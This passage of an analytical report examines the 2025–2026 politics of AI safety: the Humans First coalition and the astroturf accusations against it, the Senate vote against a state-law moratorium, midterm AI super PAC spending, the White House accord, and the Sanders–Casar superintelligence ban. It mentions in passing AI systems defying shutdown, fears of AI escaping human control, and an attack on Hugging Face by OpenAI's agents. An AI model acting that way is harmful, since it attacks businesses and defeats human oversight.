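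Advocates therefore cannot count every signature as support for their most serious claim. Bannon comes closer than most to endorsing it, because he praised Sanders's summary just after Sanders had warned that AI could escape human control. Joe Allen does not believe AI will lead to collective ruin, but he thought the warnings were compelling enough to build a movement on, even if they were exaggerated.

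### How Humans First began

Allen helped start that movement. He had worked as a concert rigger before he became a technology writer and then an editor for *War Room*. In 2025 he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, and that summer they began discussing a new organisation. In January 2026, Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, registered the organisation in California that became Humans First.

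Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing partly on NBC's reporting. The center "incubated" the group and gave it a loan, which Humans First was to repay once it raised donations. By the summer it had not done so. Kremer would not say how large the loan was, and the group did not answer when asked whether it had other funders. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, has funded the center in the past.

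Humans First launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan group with a left wing and a right wing. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, ran the left wing. Jeremy Ornstein, another organiser in the group, had made his name in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group hostile to Trump. The New Orleans participant list gives his employer as the Center for AI Safety and his job as "Movement Strategy".

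Amy Kremer ran the right-wing side of the coalition. She had been an early leader of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and later founded several groups supporting Trump. She denied that Trump had lost the 2020 election, and she helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she did not take part in the attack. This record makes it hard to accuse her of secretly being a Democrat.

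Staff at the Center for AI Safety had asked Steinhauser and others who could lead the conservative half, and Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser, recommended Kremer. Her endorsement of AI safety was therefore partly solicited, though that does not show that she was insincere. She had reportedly been interested in protests against data centres as early as 2024, and she told the Washington Examiner for *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that stories about chatbots manipulating children had drawn her in.

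The early meetings were less politically mixed than the group's structure suggested. More than 50 people came to a March meeting in a New York church, some wearing merchandise for the city's socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The three organisers who spoke all had backgrounds on the left, while Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak. The group's first meetings in Florida had featured Kremer and a local Republican official.

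At the New York meeting, the organisers asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A front for Anthropic would be unlikely to include Anthropic on that list. The pledge is therefore better evidence against the capture charge than Kremer's record, which is mainly relevant to whether AI safety is a left-wing cause.

### The conservative rebrand

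Exactly a month after the New York meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", with Kremer as chair. It began moving its left wing into a separate organisation. McCoy helped with the separation and then left. Allen, who wanted a nonpartisan movement, also left.

Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the original plan was "a great idea" in theory but would not have worked, because the left and the right talk and organise so differently. She told Transformer that people in a movement have to trust its leaders, and that her supporters and McCoy's would never agree about Trump. This is a plausible reason to separate, since a conservative can quickly lose followers who think he is joining the other side, as Cizik had shown.

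Another likely reason, according to Transformer, is that critics with access to the president, including David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, had been attacking the group's connections, and Trump distrusts political groups friendly with Democrats. Humans First hired several people with pro-Trump records, among them a former Trump campaign surrogate and a woman who had signed alternate electoral votes for him in Georgia in 2020.

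### The astroturf accusation

Jordan Schachtel wrote the most detailed attack, *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, in The Dossier. He accused effective altruists of building a fake grassroots movement to sell AI regulation to conservatives. He wrote that the group's founders were missing from its website and that Zhang and Agarwal had not publicized their jobs at the Center for AI Safety. Schachtel has an interest of his own, since he advises Innovation Council Action, which campaigns for Trump's AI agenda.

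He did not accuse every conservative ally of lying, and allowed that Bannon and Beck might have reached their views through years of worry about Silicon Valley's power. He wrote that the coalition's organisers "didn't build these views" but "harvested them". The Acton Institute had made much the same complaint about the evangelicals who signed the climate statement in 2006. The complaint is equally hard for a sincere ally to answer in both cases.

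Schachtel's claims about the group's origins are better supported than his claims about its purpose. He called the campaign "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language", a phrase that Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* also attributes to Sacks. But the May letter asked the government to vet models for dangers such as bioweapons, and the declaration that Schachtel attacked says AI must not curtail freedom of speech. Officials could abuse a power to approve models, which is a good reason to write the law narrowly but not evidence that the campaigners want censorship.

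The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, made a broader version of the accusation. It claimed that the effective altruism movement had hired half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover". In its view, the movement hires enough Republicans to look bipartisan while its staff, donors and policies remain overwhelmingly Democratic. The group put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years.

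Advocates hire Republicans to reach Republicans, as almost every interest group in Washington does. The hiring would be deceptive if the lobbyists hid their client or argued for something they did not believe, and the number of Republicans hired cannot show either. The $5.9 billion is a poor measure of spending on AI because it includes grants to nonprofits and left-of-centre causes in general.

### Kremer's reply

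Kremer answered that Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, had not donated to the Center for AI Safety for several years. She said Humans First had already separated from the center when she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she told the Washington Examiner. "I don't know who he is." She also said she was not for sale and that her critics were the ones taking money from the industry.

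Kremer's main factual claim is roughly right, since the center's last listed grant from Moskovitz's philanthropy dates from October 2023. But that money had helped to build the staff and reputation the center was still using when it set up Humans First, and Humans First still owed the center money months after she spoke. Her opinions could be entirely her own even though her organisation depended on a lender that critics distrusted.

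Her record was strong evidence against the charge that she was a Democrat, but it was irrelevant to questions about a loan. Once critics were questioning the funder instead of the speaker, Humans First needed financial accounts it could publish more than it needed another Trump supporter.

### Why the rebrand made the criticism worse

Transformer concludes that the rebrand did not quiet conservative critics and "if anything" inflamed them. In June, Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, found that Humans First used Action Network, an organising platform for progressive causes. Andreessen called the finding "concerning". In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien cited the platform and the organisers' progressive pasts as signs that the group's conservatism was a disguise. In July, Curtis (2026) made a similar accusation in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative'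 Rebellion Against Data Centers*.

These facts would have been unremarkable in March, when a nonpartisan group with a left wing could be expected to employ former climate activists and use progressive software. After the group called itself purely conservative, they looked like evidence of a lie. The group probably adopted the new label to reassure Republicans, but investigators could now try to disprove it.

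Other critics thought Kremer was all too genuine. Nathan Leamer, who helps to lead the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, compared her to a man who had led the storming of the Bastille. He said nobody was better at "rallying people to extreme causes". So opponents described Humans First both as a left-wing front and as a dangerous right-wing mob. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but the first may put off Trump's voters and the second business-minded Republicans.

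The rebrand may not be the only reason attacks increased. At around the same time, Humans First began fighting data centres, a campaign that threatened building projects as well as AI models, and the group was becoming better known. Either change could have brought more attacks even without the rebrand.

Conservative critics have used the same approach against other groups. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* examines Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which have worked on AI laws in Republican states. It emphasizes their donors, such as the philanthropies of the liberal billionaire Pierre Omidyar, and staff members' earlier jobs with Democrats.

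### How progressives reacted to Kremer

Some progressives accepted Kremer for the sake of a larger movement. McCoy spoke of the "weird bedfellows" he had made in the fight against AI companies. Brad Carson, the Democrat who co-founded Public First Action, compared the alliance to the French Resistance, in which people of opposing ideologies fought a common enemy.

Spitfire News was more wary. Its reporter noted Kremer's part in organising the January 6 rally, but worried most about what would happen if the alliance succeeded. Democrats might supply the votes for a law to protect children, which Trump's officials or Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, would then enforce. This objection applies even if Kremer is sincere about AI, and it grows stronger the more she proves her loyalty to Trump.

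The reporter also asked who paid for Humans First, and an organiser said the Center for AI Safety had incubated it. The reporter recalled that critics had called the center and similar groups a "smokescreen" for the largest AI companies, a charge the groups dispute. This suspicion differed from Schachtel's, since the connection to the center made Humans First look like a tool of the left to conservatives but a possible tool of industry to a progressive. The reporter did not think the people at the meeting had been duped, and was glad the group had brought them together.

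### Would disclosure or different money have helped?

Humans First did not keep its origins completely secret, since its organiser answered a reporter's question about them in March. But answering a reporter who asks is much weaker disclosure than telling everyone at the start. If the group had named its founders on its website, published the size and terms of the loan, and explained how it would choose its policies, it would have answered the charge of a hidden sponsor, and Schachtel could not have presented those facts as an exposure.

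It would not have answered the complaint about where the money came from. The Future of Life Institute put its own name on the October statement and the March declaration, and its funding comes mainly from a gift by Vitalik Buterin, not from Moskovitz. Schachtel still called it "another EA-funded entity". Critics determined to find a link to effective altruism will usually find one in a field this small.

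Independent money would probably have helped more with undecided listeners. Kremer could have said that conservative donors paid for a conservative group, and anyone could have checked. Coefficient Giving's own experience with right-of-centre groups suggests the same. But such donors are hard to find early enough. Many of the richest donors on the technological right oppose AI regulation, while the Center for AI Safety was willing to lend before Humans First had supporters of its own. A group that relies on such a loan could at least set a repayment date and report its progress.

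These are guesses, because no poll has asked Republicans whether they had heard of the loan or whether it changed their opinion of Kremer or of AI safety. Transformer reports that the criticism was mostly confined to X and private conversations in Washington. That audience is small, but it includes people who advise the president.

The dispute had hardly reached Kenilworth, New Jersey, where more than 30 people protested in July against a data centre planned by CoreWeave, as part of a national day of protest called by Humans First. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Some progressives had emailed beforehand to ask whether the group supported white nationalism or attacks on women's rights. Most of the protesters who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First except its name. Renee Spaziani, who had helped organise the protest, first learned of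 Kremer's connection to January 6 from a journalist on the day of the protest.

The protesters were real, which counts against the claim that the movement is fake. But they had come to stop a building project, so their presence does not show that they wanted the government to test frontier models. Most of them did not know who Kremer was, so her reputation had not brought them there either.

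## How lawmakers and voters responded to mixed coalitions

A senator can vote for an AI bill even if she suspects that the people campaigning for it work for Anthropic. She needs to know whether the bill can pass and who will defend her vote at the next election, and a varied list of supporters helps with both. Mixed coalitions may therefore affect lawmakers' decisions even if they don't improve the advocates' reputation.

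### Research on lobbying coalitions

*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) examines whether 122 lobbying coalitions got the policies they wanted on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. A coalition counted as diverse if it united different kinds of interests, such as business associations and campaign groups. Diverse coalitions succeeded significantly more often than uniform ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less often on issues that attracted few. Junk argues that policy makers look for signs of broad support when many groups are watching because they fear a backlash. Junk also argues that partners with little in common find it hard to work together, and that outside pressure gives them a reason to try.

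Most bills in the US Congress die in committee because the chair never schedules them for consideration. Geoff Lorenz (2020) examined more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 and found that committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions did no better than small ones, other things being equal, and the supporters' campaign contributions made no measurable difference. Lorenz summarises the findings in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*.

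Lorenz argues that a committee chair has little time and doesn't want to waste it on a bill that will fail after it leaves committee. Groups from many industries and causes can reach legislators from many districts, so their joint support suggests the bill will survive. Diverse opposition can also give legislators political cover. In 2017, a much wider range of groups opposed the Republican bill to replace President Obama's health law than supported it, and Lorenz suggests this protected the few Republican senators who voted no.

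Neither study proves that diversity caused the success. A bill that harms few people will attract varied supporters and pass easily, and some groups may wait to endorse a bill until it looks likely to win.

The diversity that Junk and Lorenz measured also differs from that of Bannon and Sanders. A teachers' union, an actors' union and an evangelical association represent different interests, whereas Bannon and Sanders differ mainly in ideology. Dwidar (2021) comes closer to testing ideological diversity in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, which analyses comments that groups jointly submitted on nearly 350 rules proposed by federal agencies. The agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions with varied types of organisation, but not from bipartisan ones. Coalitions also had more influence on issues that drew little public attention, which is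 hard to reconcile with Junk's result. Agency officials don't face voters, so they may need less political cover than legislators do.

A mixed coalition might give a Republican senator political cover in a primary. If a challenger says the senator's vote for AI testing helped the Democrats, the senator can reply that Bannon and dozens of pastors wanted testing too. Republican voters can accept that reply without thinking any better of the Center for AI Safety, but the reply fails if they have stopped trusting Bannon.

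### The Senate vote of 99 to 1

The best example of such a coalition at work on AI predates most of the campaigns described so far. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Large technology companies and investors had lobbied for the moratorium. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the provision so that states with AI rules would risk losing federal broadband money.

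Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against it. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, asked congressional leaders to remove it. Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn objected, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would have voted against the whole bill had she known it contained the moratorium. Bannon's programme, *War Room*, urged listeners to call their senators. Child-safety groups and unions also campaigned against the moratorium, and Dario Amodei called it too blunt.

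At the end of June, Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for laws protecting children and performers. She abandoned the deal a day later and proposed deleting the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to delete his own provision once it was clearly going to lose, and Republican leaders wanted to pass the tax bill within days. With 47 Democrats and allied independents against the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Many of the other Republicans may have joined the winning side because voting to keep a provision that was going to lose carried political risk and no benefit.

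The Republicans who mattered most also had reasons to oppose the moratorium that were unrelated to catastrophic AI. Governors were defending their states' power to make laws and their share of the broadband money. Blackburn represents Tennessee, which had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. A senator could vote to delete the moratorium without believing that AI might escape human control. The vote left the states free to act but created no federal safety rule.

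Even so, people expected to side with a Republican president and business helped defeat the moratorium, the industry's main demand. They held office or had large conservative audiences, and the decision depended on Republican votes. The victory was temporary, because the moratorium's supporters had already signalled that they would try again (Brennan Center, 2025).

### Public First's two campaigns

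In the 2026 midterm elections, Public First supported Democrats through its Jobs and Democracy PAC and Republicans through its Defending Our Values PAC. A Republican candidate could therefore accept the network's help without being backed by the same PAC as Democrats. Humans First had similarly separated its conservatives from its progressives.

In July 2026, Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the committees, announced a $15 million project for Republicans. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the project began with more than $7 million in advertising for legislators who backed AI rules, including Senators Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. Further advertisements would support a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter controls on semiconductors and other sensitive technology, and members who had kept preemption of state AI laws out of the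 annual defence bill. The project would also fund polls of conservatives.

Many of these Republicans had reasons to cooperate that had little to do with rogue AI. Someone who wants to keep advanced chips from China can support export controls without wanting to test American models. The advertisements rewarded legislators for positions they had already taken, but other Republicans could also see from them that money was available, so those who adopted these positions later look less independent.

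Public First Action at least put its own name on the project. Conservative readers could learn from the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* that the group was paying, but not where it had got most of its money. The filings of its Republican committee don't show this either. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows that the committee had raised $8.41 million by the end of September, about 94 percent of it from Public First Action, which is not allowed to use Anthropic's gifts to influence elections.

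### What each side spent

AI-focused super PACs had reported spending $72.3 million on the elections by 6 November, according to Gage. Pro-industry committees spent $27.9 million of this and pro-regulation committees spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, based on another tracker. Both totals probably exclude advertising that praises a legislator without asking for votes, which super PACs and nonprofits need not report in the same way.

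Advocates of regulation thus outspent the industry, although many of them had expected to be heavily outspent. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to the network, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

Much of the money went to one primary election. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million in New York to stop Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat who campaigned on AI safety. In a speech quoted by Fortune (2026), Lasher told both sides, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

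Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI regulation, argued that Leading the Future's attacks had helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Calvin said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But Public First's money could also explain his rise in the polls, and Calvin has an interest in persuading politicians that the industry's opposition is harmless.

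Nearly all the other candidates backed by either network won their primaries. CNBC reported that by July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First Action had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. Support from an AI safety group evidently did not ruin a Republican's chances in a primary. It may not have helped either, because both networks had good reason to choose candidates who were likely to win anyway.

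### Democrats won, and most of the Republicans lost

The two halves of Public First's campaign had very different results in the general election on 3 November. The table uses the results in Gage's guide and leaves out most safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (stronger rules) | Won: Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | Lost: Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer. Won: Pete Ricketts |
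| Leading the Future (lighter rules) | Won: Jared Moskowitz | Lost: Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout |

Public First's Republican committee spent about $4.2 million, more than half its total, supporting the four losing candidates. Ricketts, a Nebraska senator, received about $263,000.

These results are weak evidence of whether voters like AI safety, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. They gained more than 40 House seats, and Friedman (2026) reports in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* that they also gained at least seven Senate seats and five governorships. In Florida's 25th district, Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by the industry's network, beat Singer, a Republican backed by Public First. If AI policy had decided the race, the result should have pleased the advocates, so party appears to have mattered more.

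A researcher could measure the effect of Public First's support by comparing the Republicans it backed with similar Republicans in similar districts who had no such support. If its candidates lost by smaller margins, the money might have helped them, which a count of wins and losses would not show.

The same problem applies to the groups with the best record. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance campaign against candidates friendly to the AI industry, and all 11 of their targets lost. Both groups opposed the Ohio Republican Jon Husted, so that total counts him twice. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Curi reports that some Democrats had warned that opposing members of their own party could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

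Their success can also make recruitment harder for other parts of the movement. In July, Republican representative Tom Barrett of Michigan joined two Democrats to introduce a bill requiring human control over the military's use of lethal force. Tomorrow Together spent money against Barrett that autumn, and he lost. A Republican considering an AI bill might conclude that working with Democrats on it will not protect him from their allies.

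Spending across the whole campaign leaned the same way. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans by late October and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Groups promoting AI had divided their money more evenly, with $18.5 million for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats. Critics who call AI safety a Democratic project could make a stronger case with these figures than with any list of signatures.

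AI may still have influenced many votes. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters said the same of corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran, and consider AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and would have gained from a stronger claim about AI's effect.

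### The local votes on data centres

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the votes were in Ohio. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes reporting on Edgewater, Florida, which wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, which restricted companies seeking tax breaks.

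These votes are better evidence of agreement across parties than the congressional results, because people could vote against a data centre without voting for a Democrat. The national swing alone can hardly explain 40 wins out of 41. However, residents had already organised against a project in most of the places that held votes, so these places are not a fair sample of the country.

People can oppose a data centre, as in the Kenilworth protest, without wanting tests for frontier models. Sanders and Bannon both oppose data centres, but the residents had their own reasons to object.

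Politicians are more divided than these voters were. Newsweek rated members of Congress from 1 (most sceptical of AI) to 5 (most enthusiastic). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, and Hendrix (2026) collected victory speeches on the same theme in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*. Sherrod Brown, who beat Husted in Ohio, told supporters, "I do not work for data centers." A year earlier, Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* had found local candidates of both parties winning votes by campaigning against AI or for limits on its growth. If Democrats now claim the issue as theirs, conservative allies will have a harder time persuading Republicans that it is bipartisan.

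Defeat might also push Republicans in the other direction. Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, urged the party to write Trump's accord with the AI companies into law so that it could win on the issue by 2028 (Spicer 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). His background makes him an unlikely ally. His argument is about winning elections, and it would appeal even to a Republican who had no fear of superintelligence.

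### The White House accord

Trump signed that accord, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026, fifteen days after calling the fear of AI a hoax. It is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord is not limited to the hypothetical systems that the advocates want to ban.

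On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) also reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before that deadline.

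Under the accord, the conservatives who wrote to Trump in May get some of the outside scrutiny they asked for, but not the government veto. Trump has shown little sign of going further. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Two weeks after Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, Trump acted through executive power, as Bannon had wanted. The timing is weak evidence of influence, because Trump often prefers executive action and the heads of the largest AI companies, whose consent a voluntary accord needs, had publicly backed a slowdown earlier in the month. Bannon's support may have made it easier for Trump to change course without seeming to give in to Democrats, but no public record shows that it did.

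### The Sanders–Casar bill

Bernie Sanders's Senate office announced a much stricter proposal on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban systems that surpass human intelligence or can overthrow governments, and systems with other dangerous abilities, such as defying a shutdown command. It would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency wrote safety rules. Companies that broke the law would face dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek international agreements against superintelligence.

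The announcement named no Republican sponsor. It cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and blamed "AI oligarchs", whom Bannon also targets. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described the proposal as outside the usual divide between left and right, but said it was unclear how much support it would get. Bannon did not adopt the bill when he and Sanders shared a stage twelve days later.

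Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in September. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that in November Casar named a narrower measure as a priority for the next Congress. It would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Sanders again demanded the full ban in a Senate speech in early December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

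### Incidents, companies and public opinion

Unlikely allies probably mattered most in the July 2025 vote on the moratorium. The attack on Hugging Face was still a year away, and the largest companies wanted the moratorium, so neither a dramatic incident nor industry opposition can explain its defeat. Public opinion may have helped, but it had not stopped the House from passing the measure. Republican governors and a few senators changed the outcome because they had power over it.

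By September 2026, the allies were only one of many sources of pressure on the White House. AI agents had attacked a business, news of a researcher's resignation had reached millions of people, rival executives were asking for limits, and polls showed worry in both parties. Any of these could have moved the White House, so another conservative voice mattered less unless Trump was listening to that voice in particular.

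The next Congress will be a better test. Democrats won control of both chambers (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), but they will hold fewer than the 60 Senate seats needed to stop a minority from blocking a vote by filibuster, and Trump can veto what they pass. Leading the Future also pointed to the need for 60 votes in October, when it told advocates to build "a broad coalition for action". Lorenz found that varied support helped a bill most under this kind of divided government. If the conservative allies have influence in Washington, Republican senators should begin to sponsor AI safety bills in 2027.
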